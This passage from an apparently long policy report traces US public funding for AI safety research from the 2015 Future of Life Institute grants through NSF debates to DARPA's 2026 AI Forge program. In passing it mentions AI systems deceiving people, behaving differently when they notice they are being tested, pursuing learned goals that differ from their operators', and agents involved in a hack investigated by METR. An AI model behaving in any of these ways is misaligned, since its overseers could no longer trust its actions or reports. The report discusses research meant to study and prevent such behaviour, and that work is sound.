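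According to *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy's staff read many of the applications and then added $1,186,000 because they thought Elon Musk's $6 million would leave good projects unfunded. They called the competition the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on the subject. They were very impressed with the applicants overall, but found significantly fewer very strong proposals than the institute's count had led them to expect. They also thought some of the winners would probably have found money elsewhere, though it was far from clear that most would have.

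The grants were small, averaging about $190,000 for the whole project, little more than a median NSF grant now pays in a single year. The institute told finalists, after advice from reviewers, that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and it capped university overhead at 15 percent. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were part of the reason. It also noticed that deep learning was underrepresented among the winners.

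The competition is good evidence that academics would apply, including for speculative projects, but weaker evidence about how much NSF could have spent well in 2015. The applicants came from all over the world and from law and economics as well as computer science, so American computer scientists asked for only part of the $100 million. But NSF's larger grants might have kept some applicants from withdrawing.

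### Long-term safety in the federal plans

By the following year NSF's supporters could also point to the government's own words. The 2016 strategic plan had a section headed "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". Value alignment means getting an AI system's goals to match what people want. The task force's concern was that AI systems might eventually rewrite large parts of their own software, and it called for four kinds of research:

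- ways for a system to monitor itself and check that its behavior still fits its designers' original goals;
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it;
- methods for a system to infer its users' values, goals or intentions;
- sets of values that a system provably could not change by modifying itself.

The National Science and Technology Council played down superintelligence in the same year, but an applicant in 2017 could still have quoted the strategic plan under NSF's broader impacts criterion as a sign of national need.

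Later versions kept the subject. NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* lists "Ensure the safety and security of AI systems" as the fourth strategy in the 2019 update, as in 2016. When the White House asked for comments on a further revision, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, responded to the wording of the 2016 plan and agreed that value alignment was an important open research area (GCRI 2022). The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) went further and named "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence". It also listed specification gaming, in which a system meets its numerical targets without doing what people wanted. The White House called such risks difficult to quantify and said they needed more research.

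These plans set priorities and left the budgets to the agencies. The best public accounts of what the agencies spent are in annual reports to Congress. The latest, the *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026), also comes from the National Science and Technology Council. It divides federal computing research into twelve areas, one of which is AI, and estimates how much AI research the agencies do under the other eleven.

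| Fiscal year | NSF, AI area | All agencies, AI area | All agencies, with AI work in other areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, actual | $550 million | $2.24 billion | $3.91 billion |
| 2025, estimated | $549 million | $2.36 billion | $4.19 billion |
| 2026, requested | $412 million | $1.83 billion | $2.82 billion |

Safety is not one of the twelve areas. The closest match within AI is a focus on "security and resilience", where NSTC puts research on making systems easier to interpret, control and steer. That focus also covers defenses against cyberattacks and data leaks, and NSTC gives no dollar figure for it. These tables therefore don't show whether the government spent $5 million or $200 million on the four kinds of research that the task force called for in 2016.

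NSF's dedicated safety program, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which it ran with private partners, began with $10.9 million in awards, according to NSF. That is about 2 percent of what NSF spent in its AI area in 2024. Federal funding for AI research grew a great deal after 2016, and long-term safety was an official goal throughout, but there is little sign that much of the new money went to it.

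### The 2022 campaign

In early 2022, a group of researchers tried to get NSF to fund AI safety research by name. NSF had launched the Convergence Accelerator in 2019 to fund teams from several disciplines that turn research into practical solutions. For each round, the program asks the public for ideas and then picks a few topics. NSF opened its request for 2023 topics on December 13, 2021, and accepted ideas until the end of February, according to COSSA's *NSF Announces Topics for 2022 Convergence Accelerator*.

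Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a researcher whom the program had funded to work on disinformation, raised the idea on an email list about AI safety. Evan Murphy then quoted her message in an online appeal, *Action: Help expand funding for AI Safety by coordinating on NSF response* (2022). They asked supporters to sign up and then, over about five weeks, take a few small steps to coordinate their responses, so that different people would send NSF distinct but related proposals for AI safety as a topic.

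By Dori-Hacohen's account, a large group of grantees had answered an earlier request in the same coordinated way, and their response led NSF to choose disinformation as one of its two topics for 2021. The choice brought $9 million in federal funding and many further opportunities for the people who won it.

Her main argument was that new grants would lead more researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps move their work toward it. She expected that effect to outlast the results of any particular project. Her prediction matched Dietterich's, and she had seen a similar call draw people into her own field. She also argued that the NSF staff who read the responses have great influence over a field, and that even a failed campaign might leave them more inclined to see AI safety as important. This was a sensible point, since program officers have discretion over borderline proposals.

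Supporters also hoped that NSF funding would give AI safety research legitimacy. Private donors paid for almost all of it at the time, and a gift from a little-known foundation may not carry the weight in universities that an NSF grant does. An NSF grant can help a young professor persuade a department that the subject is real computer science. One commenter who doubted the grants would be any good still agreed that they could significantly raise the field's prestige.

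Other commenters thought NSF money would dilute or distort the field. Some also said that AI safety had plenty of money and too few good applicants. Murphy answered that this could reverse quickly if more people became interested, and that nobody should assume the surplus would last through 2023. He suggested guarding against vague grants by asking the NSF to fund something specific, such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the individual parts of a neural network compute.

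The Convergence Accelerator was an awkward fit for long-term research, though. NSF asked respondents which companies, agencies and other groups would need to take part, which of them they had already contacted, and what useful products a team could deliver within three years, according to Tufts University's *Opportunity to Submit Ideas for Future NSF Convergence Accelerator Topics*. Somebody proposing better tools for inspecting neural networks could answer those questions, but a theory of machines that accept being switched off would have been unlikely to yield a useful product in that time.

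NSF chose equitable water solutions, real-world chemical sensing and bio-inspired design. According to NSF, it later put $9.8 million into the water topic, about as much as Dori-Hacohen's precedent had suggested a chosen topic would receive.

The campaign failed at its immediate goal, but the outcome is weak evidence about NSF's opinion of AI safety. The agency had only three places, and it wanted projects that people could soon put to use. It had also shown that it would take AI topics. According to SSTI, a science policy nonprofit, one of its 2019 tracks dealt with AI and future jobs. NSF opened its own AI safety program the next year through a different call.

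### The case in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now argue for public funding mostly by pointing to AI systems already in use. Alur, Durrett and colleagues (2025), in *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, start from the observation that users can't see how today's complex models reason and that the models come with no safety guarantees. As academics in a field that depends on grants, they have an interest in the matter, but their starting point is easy to check and doesn't depend on any forecast about superintelligence. An applicant who takes this approach can test a method on an existing model, which avoids much of the difficulty that Russell described in 2014.

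The Trump administration has adopted some of the same priorities. In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House promised a new national strategic plan for AI research, and Zhang reports that the priorities for that plan include fundamental advances in interpretability, control and robustness. MeriTalk reported that the White House science office also named interpretability and security among its research priorities in a memo. In August 2026 the office published a technology strategy that lists "interpretability and control" among twelve subfields of AI and autonomy, along with robotics and swarm intelligence, according to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026).

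This is a mixed result for NSF's supporters. The new vocabulary gives reviewers something they can measure, and research on controlling AI systems could well include the off-switch problem. The public-goods argument also still applies, since NSTC describes federal AI research as a deliberate complement to the research industry already funds. But the White House's 2023 plan had named existential risk as a research need, and an applicant can do good work on interpretability without asking whether the results would hold for a much more capable system.

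For fiscal 2026, the president requested 25 percent less for NSF's AI area than the agency received for it in 2025. Congress can give NSF more than that, but if it doesn't, safety researchers will be competing for a share of a smaller total.

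## The view that federal grants would distort the field

Some people who wanted much more AI safety research also wanted NSF to stay out of it. They explained why in January 2022, in online comments on the campaign to make AI safety a Convergence Accelerator topic. Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, a forum where people had discussed AI risk for years, thought NSF's involvement was "likely net-negative for the world". When Evan Murphy, who had written the campaign's appeal, asked him why, Habryka gave five reasons, which he called a very rough outline.

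### Plentiful money and unhappy grantees

He first argued that private donors already gave so much that even a large NSF contribution would barely raise the total. In the discussion under *Action*, a commenter called Larks wrote that at least four major private groups were funding AI safety research and that all of them struggled to find enough good applicants. NSF spent about $8.5 billion a year, but this program came to only $12.5 million. Larks could not imagine NSF putting even 2 percent of its budget, or $170 million, into AI safety in 2023, and was confident that private donors would fund that amount in good proposals if anyone wrote them.

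Larks was right about the scale, since NSF's own safety program began with $10.9 million in awards. Larks's forecast that private money would stay abundant looks weaker, because the field's main private funder later called efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded" in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*. Larks also argued that if the big donors lost interest, they would probably have good reasons, but donors can also stop giving because they have lost their money.

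Plentiful private money would make NSF grants unnecessary, but it wouldn't make them harmful. Habryka based his claim of harm on conversations with several people at AI alignment and related organizations who had taken money from NSF or other parts of government. He thought all of them regretted it and had found that it strongly distorted their research. He gave no names, numbers or examples of projects that changed direction, so nobody else can check the claim. People with complaints may also have been more likely to raise the subject. By contrast, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose email started the campaign, had taken NSF money and wanted more of it for her colleagues.

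The time spent on applications is another likely source of regret, and it is easier to measure. *AI safety orgs should apply for government grants*, a later post, cites a survey of federally funded astronomers and psychologists in the US. An average proposal took the lead researcher 116 hours and the co-investigators another 55, or about a month of full-time work. If one proposal in five succeeds, each grant takes about five months of work. Private safety funders sometimes ask for two pages. A researcher with a choice would sensibly go to the private funder, but the time spent applying isn't evidence of whether NSF money changes what people study.

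### Relabeled work

Larks worried more about who would take the money. If the best safety researchers stayed with private donors, the NSF grants would go largely to academics in related fields who could describe their existing work as safety research. Reviewers with impressive qualifications might not understand the problem well enough to notice. Larks thought something similar had happened with "AI Ethics", but gave no evidence. In the LessWrong discussion of *Action*, another commenter did not mind unimportant grants but feared that a large number of papers that missed the point would make the subject less respectable.

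Murphy thought the chance of more good research was worth NSF wasting some money. His idea of limiting the grants to something like mechanistic interpretability would make relabeling harder, because a reviewer can easily tell whether a project involves looking inside a neural network. It would also exclude most theoretical work on the off-switch problem.

Larks's argument is plausible, but it applies to any funder that announces money for a new subject. Some of the Future of Life Institute's privately funded 2015 grants went to projects close to ordinary computer science. NSF may be more vulnerable because it draws its reviewers from established fields. The grants it has made since 2023 are better evidence than the commenters had.

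*AI safety orgs should apply for government grants* shares Larks's premise but reaches the opposite conclusion. It predicts that governments will put much more money into AI safety without knowing what to fund. Well-connected nonprofits with little expertise would then take most of it, and officials would judge later proposals by the ones they had already approved. The paper therefore argues that serious safety researchers should apply early and set the standard. This is a good answer to Larks if public money is coming anyway. In 2022, however, the campaigners still had to decide whether to ask for a program, so Larks's worry was stronger then.

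### An early paradigm

Another commenter on LessWrong thought that mainstream funding could arrive too soon. Academics would build careers on the current framing of the problem, making it harder for better ideas to gain acceptance. If a small group outside academia, left alone for one more year, found a framing that let academics solve the problem two years faster, waiting would bring the solution forward by a year. The commenter put the chance of something like this at 6 percent or more.

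If the chance of losing a year is 6 percent, the grants look worthwhile. The expected loss is about three weeks, so extra researchers would only have to save a little more than that in the other cases. One supporter argued similarly that more funding would probably speed the field up at least slightly. But 6 percent was the commenter's minimum, and someone who thinks the chance is 50 percent would want the grants to save a full year in the other half of cases.

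The 2015 grants offer some support for the worry. Few of the winners worked on deep learning, which later produced the systems that most safety researchers now study. A large federal program that year might have trained many doctoral students in methods that soon mattered less. Grants of three or four years limit the damage, because the agency can change course when they end. The commenter asked only for precautions, and funding several approaches at once would be one.

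### Dangerous research and AI races

Gain-of-function studies give a virus or other pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, so that scientists can learn what to prepare for. Critics fear that the altered pathogen could escape. A commenter in the LessWrong thread believed that federal agencies had funded a substantial part of this work, probably more through the National Institutes of Health than through NSF. The commenter asked what would stop NSF grantees from doing something similar with AI. For example, a researcher might train a model to deceive people to test ways of detecting deception. Another commenter thought the time was right for grants on interpretability and on "progressively more ambitious attempts to make general-ish AI", which is close to what the first commenter feared.

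The worry is reasonable for safety research in general, but it is a weak reason to single out NSF. A typical NSF grant can't buy the computing power used to train a leading model. Training from human feedback, which began partly as safety research and made chatbots much more useful, came out of a company without a federal grant. The commenter who raised gain-of-function leaned only slightly against NSF involvement. They thought it would most likely reduce AI risk modestly, but the harm in the worst cases seemed much larger than that benefit.

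Habryka had a related concern that prestigious research on the dangers of advanced AI might encourage governments and companies to race to build it, by also showing them how powerful it could be. He found it plausible that publishing *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on those dangers, had been "quite bad for the world", though he said he was still quite confused about the question.

Murphy had partly anticipated this in the appeal, where he wrote that a request for research grants was unlikely to affect US policy directly. But some supporters hoped that NSF's approval would make safety research more credible to policymakers. If it did, it could also bring the kind of attention Habryka feared. The effect would probably be small, because publicly available chatbots have drawn far more attention to what AI can do since late 2022 than a few million dollars in university grants could.

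### Political attack

Habryka also expected NSF's involvement to attract "adversarial actors" who would distract and disrupt the field. He didn't say who they were. If he meant political opponents, the best evidence for his prediction comes from disinformation research, which Dori-Hacohen had held up as a model.

In February 2024 a Republican-led House subcommittee accused NSF of funding research designed to silence conservatives. Hours later it subpoenaed the agency's records, according to the Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024). The College Fix's *NSF paid universities to develop AI censorship tools for social media* reports that the disputed grants came from NSF's Convergence Accelerator, beginning in 2021. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, senior Democrats on the House science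 committee called the accusations part of a year-long effort to intimidate scientists.

The next administration went further, and in April 2025 NSF canceled more than 400 grants, according to Nextgov's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). The agency said it was ending awards that did not fit its priorities, including those on misinformation and diversity, The New York Times reported in *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025). One of the canceled grants funded Dori-Hacohen's project on using AI to detect false health information. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, counted 174 "misinformation" grants from the first Trump administration and 207 from the Biden administration, so the subject once had support under both parties.

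This is much stronger evidence than the private conversations. The current White House favors research on interpretability and control, but a later administration could oppose it, and NSF can cancel a grant while a doctoral student is halfway through a thesis. That risk is a good reason for the field to keep its private donors, but a weaker reason to refuse federal money, since the canceled projects might never have started without it.

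### How nanotechnology got its money

Habryka's remaining reason was that he believed agencies like NSF had derailed several fields by distorting their incentives. He named only nanotechnology, and there is enough of a public record to check that example.

Nanotechnology now means engineering at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometers, or billionths of a meter, but the word first reached the public with a more dramatic meaning. K. Eric Drexler, an MIT-trained engineer, imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that would build almost any object by placing reactive molecules exactly where needed. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described the wealth that such machines might bring and the danger of machines that copy themselves. He later called the idea molecular manufacturing, to distinguish it from the other work that people had begun to call nanotechnology.

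*Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray 2005) traces how this became federal policy. In 1992 Drexler testified to a Senate subcommittee led by Al Gore, who was enthusiastic, but many scientists thought Drexler's claims were closer to science fiction. Mihail Roco, an NSF engineer who wanted to strip nanotechnology of its exaggerated claims, did the most to win funding. He began with a program of about $3 million in 1991, and in March 1999 he presented the White House with a plan for about $500 million a year.

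Some of the exaggeration returned once the plan needed votes. Neal Lane, who advised President Clinton on science, talked to a House subcommittee about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea that McCray says came straight from Drexler's writings. Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. He proposed raising federal spending on the field from $270 million to $495 million, according to Lane and Kalil (2005), who both worked on the plan in the White House. Congress approved $465 million, and by 2004 agencies were spending almost $1 billion a year.

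The initiative coordinates federal agencies' work but gives out no grants itself, so researchers got the money through NSF, the Defense Department and others. It funded new materials, electronics, biological sensors and basic research by small teams. By 2005 the main products on sale were stain-resistant pants and improved cosmetics. About a decade after the initiative began, Adam Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis that none of the federal money had gone to the kind of nanotechnology Drexler proposed.

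Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, argued that a "funding coalition" of grant winners had narrowed the field to exclude his vision, partly out of fear that public concern about that vision's dangers would threaten research budgets. However, the White House had presented the National Nanotechnology Initiative from the start as growing out of chemistry, physics, biology and materials research. Whatever the speeches promised, anyone who read the plan could see that researchers in those fields were likely to get the grants.

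### The argument between Drexler and Smalley

Drexler's best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had won a Nobel Prize and had lobbied Congress for the initiative. Smalley said reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had got him started in nanotechnology, but he didn't believe assemblers were physically possible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which the two men argued about this.

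Smalley had earlier imagined an assembler as a hand that picks up single atoms. He argued that its fingers, being made of atoms too, would be too fat to fit around the work and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring whole molecules together in the right position and let them react, much as enzymes do in living cells.

Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. The ones we know work in water, and they can't make silicon crystals, steel or most of the other materials that modern technology needs. He asked Drexler to describe any chemistry he had in mind that worked without water. Drexler answered that his tiny factories would contain no enzymes. Computers would control conveyors and positioning devices, and holding molecules precisely in place would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley thought this ignored how chemistry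 works, because pushing two molecules together usually gives the wrong reaction. He suspected that very few reactions would work reliably.

Neither man could settle the matter with an experiment. Drexler had detailed calculations, and Smalley had good reasons to doubt that real molecules would behave as the calculations required. But Smalley also took the fact that Drexler had not provided a working strategy as a sign that the idea could not work, which doesn't follow. He ended by accusing Drexler and his allies of having "scared our children" with stories of self-copying robots. Baum notes that Smalley thought these stories threatened public support for nanotechnology.

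The letters also illustrate Habryka's worry about races. Drexler, who had warned of the dangers of molecular manufacturing for years, argued that those dangers made vigorous research by the US and its allies essential. He wrote that in a competitive world, failing to develop the technology would be like disarming unilaterally.

### The study that Congress dropped

Drexler nearly got the independent scientific review he asked for. In 2003 the House version of a nanotechnology bill called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, but the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove it. Nathan Tinker, the group's executive vice president, described the request in Semiconductor Digest's *Nano re-created in business's image; is this the best of all futures?* (2004). The alliance wanted the government to concentrate on technologies with a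 fairly clear market within about 15 years. Tinker doubted that anyone would learn much from the study, which might have cost $5 million.

The final law asked for a study of "molecular self-assembly" instead. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into structures without a machine to place them, as water does when it freezes into ice. The New Atlantis complained that this made the study useless, since people had already achieved self-assembly. The same law authorized $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years, so the deleted study would have cost just over 0.1% of that.

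The committee that carried out the new study considered the larger question anyway. In the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), it concluded that Drexler's arguments used accepted scientific knowledge, but that it could not judge whether the machines would work well enough to be practical. Nobody could reliably predict their speed, error rates or energy efficiency, because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas in a laboratory. The tools needed to build the machines did not exist either, and a computer model showing that a structure would be stable doesn't show how to make it. The committee said the arguments did not yet amount to a research plan.

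The committee compared this kind of work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space with rockets, published decades before anyone could build such a rocket. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments to test the abstract models and help guide the long-term vision. It also suggested identifying the first experimental steps and some small demonstrations that would be useful in themselves. In his 2014 plan for AI risk research, Stuart Russell had also wanted a framework in place before public funding.

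### Distortion or sound judgment?

The agencies were right not to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on molecular assemblers. The 2006 committee took the idea seriously but found no plan that a large program could follow. Chemists and materials scientists, by contrast, had experiments ready to run that reviewers could judge.

The decision to drop the feasibility study is harder to defend. Politicians had used Drexler's vision to help sell the initiative, but a business group then persuaded Congress not to spend a tiny part of the money on checking whether the vision was sound. If Keiper is right, the experiments the committee recommended were not done either.

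"Derailed" is still too strong a word. In an open letter to the president, Drexler complained that short-term work had drawn resources away from molecular machines, though he conceded that the work was worth doing. But McCray's history describes no federal assembler program before 2000 that the initiative could have displaced. Richard Jones, a physicist who wrote a book on nanotechnology, replied to Keiper that the story of a hijacked vision was "hugely misleading at almost every point". He thought the initiative had probably paid for some experiments with a method related to Drexler's, which used microscope tips to drive chemical reactions and had proved harder and less useful than expected. Jones also estimated that the US did only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research. Other countries, which had no stake in the American quarrel, had not built an assembler either.

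The history of nanotechnology funding therefore supports Larks's view more than Habryka's. A bold idea attracted a large budget, and established researchers took most of the money for work that shared the idea's name. The same could happen to long-term AI safety, especially if the people running a program worry that talk of danger will lose them support. But safety researchers in 2026 have an advantage Drexler lacked, because they can experiment on existing AI systems that share some features with the ones they fear.

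Drexler also thought that ordinary grants were the wrong way to pursue his goal. He told Smalley that uncoordinated science projects could never achieve molecular manufacturing, which would take a coordinated engineering effort in which teams designed parts to work together. NSF's project grants are poorly suited to such an effort.

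## The view that a defense research agency is the better funder

DARPA exists to run efforts much like the coordinated one Drexler wanted. Someone who finds NSF too cautious, or too easily captured by established fields, could therefore argue that long-term AI safety belongs at DARPA. The argument depends mostly on the freedom of DARPA's program managers.

### One manager instead of a panel

An NSF proposal usually needs several reviewers to like it, whereas an idea at DARPA needs one manager who believes in it and can persuade the agency's leadership. Suppose one expert in ten sees promise in research on the off-switch problem. If a proposal needs the support of at least two of three reviewers picked at random from those experts, its chance of getting that support is under 3 percent. If DARPA has 20 managers who might take up the idea, and each also has a one-in-ten chance of liking it,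 the chance that at least one does is about 88 percent.

The numbers in this example are invented, and a manager who likes an idea may still prefer another. NSF's program officers can also overrule lukewarm reviews. But the example shows why an unpopular idea may have a better chance of being funded at an agency where one supporter is enough.

Bad ideas benefit in the same way, so DARPA needs a way to drop them. Granted AI, a grant-search company, describes how this works in CyPhER Forge, a 36-month DARPA program whose second phase includes flight tests. Before that phase starts, DARPA decides which teams to keep. It can drop a team whose technology is late and give more resources to one on schedule. An ordinary NSF grant has no such checkpoint halfway through.

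The method could fail on problems that lack a test as clear as a flight test, which shows whether an aircraft flies as predicted. For the off-switch problem, a manager would have to set a substitute milestone, such as a proof about an idealized agent or an experiment on a current model, and teams might get very good at meeting it without solving the original problem. Managers leave after a few years, and their successors may not share their enthusiasm. A manager at a defense agency also has to explain why the military should care about the research.

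According to DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, the agency invested more than $2 billion in AI through its AI Next campaign, which began in 2018, and then started an initiative on making AI systems trustworthy. NSF has begun to borrow from DARPA's approach by putting $1.5 billion over ten years into X-Labs, independent teams outside traditional institutions whose federal funding depends on milestones.

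DARPA's older programs in high-assurance computing provide most of the evidence on what its managers can achieve. The best test for AI safety is AI Forge, the joint program of DARPA and NSF.

### From the AI Action Plan to a call for proposals

AI Forge began as one sentence in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan called for DARPA to lead a program, in collaboration with CAISI and NSF, to advance AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. Interpretability researchers try to make an AI system's behavior understandable to people, and control researchers try to make the system reliably do what people intend. A system is adversarially robust if it keeps working properly when someone deliberately attacks it.

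The Action Plan also included a research provision on automated laboratories that can speed up science with AI. NSF is carrying it out with a $400 million network of "programmable cloud laboratories", which will receive funding for four years. Another provision asked a consortium run by NIST to work with industry on the science of measuring AI.

DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 to decide what the new program should study. *AI Forge* (2026), the resulting report, says the participants included eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies, and other government officials. They agreed on a list of problems. DARPA also drew on conversations with the Action Plan's writers.

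The agency published the report on June 1, 2026, with 15 "Critical AI Challenges for National Security". On the same day it asked universities to describe their expertise. The request, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), gave them three weeks to respond in no more than eight pages. Each university could send only one response, authorized by its provost, its vice president for research or someone of similar rank.

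Nearly 130 responses arrived, which *AI Forge*, DARPA's page on the program, presents as proof of an urgent national demand. But responding committed a university to very little and put it on a list of possible partners, so most research offices had good reason to do it. The 300 applications that the Future of Life Institute received in 2015 were stronger evidence of interest, since each described an actual project.

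### How the program works

DARPA and its partners set up a forum of universities, AI companies and government agencies, which the nonprofit Riverside Research administers. *About AI Forge*, from GovSignals, the company that operates the program's website, explains the process. Riverside posts a call for proposals to the universities in the forum, and teams respond with a five-page abstract on one of the challenges. The program's Governing Council invites some teams to present their projects at a Pitch Day and then chooses the winners. Riverside negotiates a contract with each winning university, and a year later the team demonstrates its results to the council.

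DARPA expects to fund several projects a year, at $750,000 to $3 million or more each. It capped first-cycle budgets at $1.5 million, including the university's overhead, which is still several times what an NSF grant pays in a year. The lead researcher must spend at least a fifth of their working time on the project.

DARPA also promises university researchers access to leading AI models and the computing power to study them, which a professor on an ordinary grant could rarely afford. Applicants estimate how much computing power or how many model credits they need, and these don't count toward the main budget. DARPA sets no fixed limit but expects a realistic estimate with reasons.

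In return, the teams have to share what they make. DARPA told universities unwilling to share intellectual property not to respond. GovSignals advises teams to use an open-source license that lets anyone copy and adapt their work. Sharing fits the public-goods argument for federal money, since other developers can use the results.

Other rules limit who can apply. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project, although other foreign researchers can take part with approval. Each university can submit only one abstract per cycle, and if it sends several, the program evaluates only the first that meets the requirements. Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, which have many AI researchers, get one each, the same as a university with a handful. The university's administration also has to endorse the abstract, so a professor with an unpopular idea may have to persuade the university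 before anyone at DARPA sees it.

These rules make AI Forge a poor example of a funder where one manager can take a chance on a project. Its manager, Matthew Marge, announced the June launch in a letter reproduced in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, but a council picks the projects. DARPA, NSF and CAISI govern the forum together, according to Granted AI, so an unusual proposal may again need several people to agree on it.

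### Three of the challenges

DARPA divided its 15 challenges equally among control, robustness and interpretability. The control challenges are about keeping AI systems within the limits people set, correcting them when they go wrong, and overseeing them as they become more capable. The robustness challenges include protecting a model from false data an enemy has slipped into its training material. Three of the interpretability challenges illustrate the work a research team would do.

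One is about what causes a model's answers. Researchers can already find patterns inside a neural network that tend to appear when it gives a certain answer, but a pattern can accompany an answer without producing it. Researchers can test this by changing the pattern and seeing whether the answer changes. DARPA considers such methods promising but still close to academic demonstrations. It wants them to work well enough that an operator can predict what a model will do, even under stress. A team could measure its progress by predicting a model's failures and counting how many predictions come true.

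The program's arrangements could make this challenge harder. In the first cycle, teams get their models and computing through the cloud. Credits for a commercial model normally give access to its answers but not its internal workings. Unless the companies offer more access, teams may have to study models that developers have published in full, which are usually less capable.

Another challenge deals with failures that take a long time to appear. For example, an AI agent managing a warehouse might misread a supplier's message on the third day, causing the warehouse to run out of a part on the twentieth. An investigator who can't look inside the model could rerun the month several times, changing one message each time, until the shortage disappears. DARPA says that existing methods of this kind work only over short stretches of behavior. It wants tools that can trace a failure back through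 many steps, monitor systems, and keep records that others can verify.

METR's investigation of the hack by OpenAI's agents showed that this is a practical problem in 2026. A university team with good tools for such investigations would be useful well outside the military.

The last of the three concerns how people can check the work of an AI system that knows more than they do. A computer can check a mathematical proof the system writes, but if the system recommends one line of research over another, nobody may know for years whether the advice was good. DARPA suggests questioning human experts in better ways and using other AI systems as judges, and it wants tests of whether those judges are reliable. It calls part of this work "scalable oversight", a term the Future of Humanity Institute used in 2016 for one of its four topics that were ready for funding. A defense program therefore now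 includes at least one classic question of long-term safety.

DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months. The second list, shown in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, has nine challenges instead of 15. Checking AI-generated science has moved to a new fourth subject, AI assurance, which also covers how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. Interpretability now has two challenges instead of five, one on predicting failures and one on establishing their causes.

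### What the first cycle has awarded

The first cycle has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, but the sponsors do not seem to have announced any winners. GovSignals showed no active projects in late August. DARPA's program page listed no awards in late October, and the GovSignals page for the second cycle listed none in late November.

This is not a long delay, since universities answered DARPA's first request only in June and NSF allows itself six months to decide on a proposal. But nobody can yet judge the program by the work it has funded. Even if a team had started in early December, it would not demonstrate its results until the end of 2027. By then the sponsors should have issued two or three more calls for proposals.

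AI Forge's total budget is also unclear. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age* reprints a release from the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department. The release describes the department's agreement to work with NSF and gives AI Forge's budget as $40 million, but doesn't say over what period. If each project received the first cycle's maximum, that would pay for about 26 projects, before any costs for computing or administration. The $40 million is nearly four times what NSF's own AI safety program gave out in its first awards, but only a fifth of the $200 million that the department is setting aside for programmable cloud laboratories.

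### Is a year long enough?

Many long-term questions take more than twelve months to study. A doctoral student usually needs about five years, so a professor can't safely recruit one for an AI Forge project without money from somewhere else. A team also has to show the council something at the end, which favors work already under way. A year might be enough to collect a few hundred long failures of AI agents and test a tool for tracing their causes, but it is probably too short to develop a theory of when a system more capable than its operators would accept being switched off.

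The limit comes from this program's design, because other parts of the military fund slower work. In *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation*, Ventsias (2026) reports on a five-year, $7.5 million defense grant to researchers at five universities, led by Rutgers. They want to combine machine learning, which handles messy data well but makes mistakes that are hard to explain, with systems that follow explicit logical rules. The grant averages $1.5 million a year, the same as the AI Forge cap. The project isn't about highly advanced AI, but its mathematical approach resembles that of much long-term safety research.

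Short projects have some advantages in a field that changes this quickly. The hack that METR investigated raised questions in the summer of 2026 that few people would have put in a proposal a year earlier. A program with a new call every six months can take up such questions soon after they arise, more easily than an AI institute with a five-year theme. If a project fails, DARPA loses one year's funding instead of four. Universities can also apply again in later cycles, so a successful team could in principle run several projects in succession.

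A team that plans to do so is taking a risk, though. Its next proposal has to match the challenges listed for that cycle, and the list shrank by six between the first cycle and the second. A researcher whose subject has been dropped would have to reword the project or look for another funder. DARPA also hopes each project will reduce the risk of an idea enough for AI companies to invest in it. That could work for a tool companies will soon want for their products, but research that still earns no money after a year would need a more patient funder.

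### Problems chosen by consensus

The workshop that drew up the challenges is a second reason for doubt. DARPA's main attraction is that one person there can back an idea that most experts reject, but a list acceptable to eight companies and more than fifteen agencies is likely to leave such ideas out. DARPA does not mention universities among the participants, although universities will do the research.

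The companies also have their own interests. DARPA advertises the program to them as a way to "expand national security credibility" and to help shape the tools for verifying future AI systems. A company that hopes to sell AI to the military would rather see research that helps its models pass a certification test than a finding that no current model should be trusted with a certain kind of decision. Company representatives who join the forum may also see what universities sent in response to DARPA's June request. DARPA told universities this in advance and warned them to leave out confidential material.

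It is also odd to ask companies to help choose the problems, since the program is justified by the claim that companies neglect them for lack of an immediate commercial payoff. But a company's researchers can know which problems their employer won't pay for, and they have seen failures that outsiders haven't. METR's unpublished findings from Anthropic suggest that professors may be missing a lot. The finished list does include unwelcome subjects. DARPA writes openly about AI systems whose learned goals differ from what their operators intended, and about systems that behave differently because they have noticed they are being tested.

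A better safeguard would be to let applicants propose a challenge that isn't on the list. The first cycle's rules required each abstract to address one of the published challenges, so someone with a new idea about the problem itself had to wait for a revision or apply to NSF.

### Military needs and general safety

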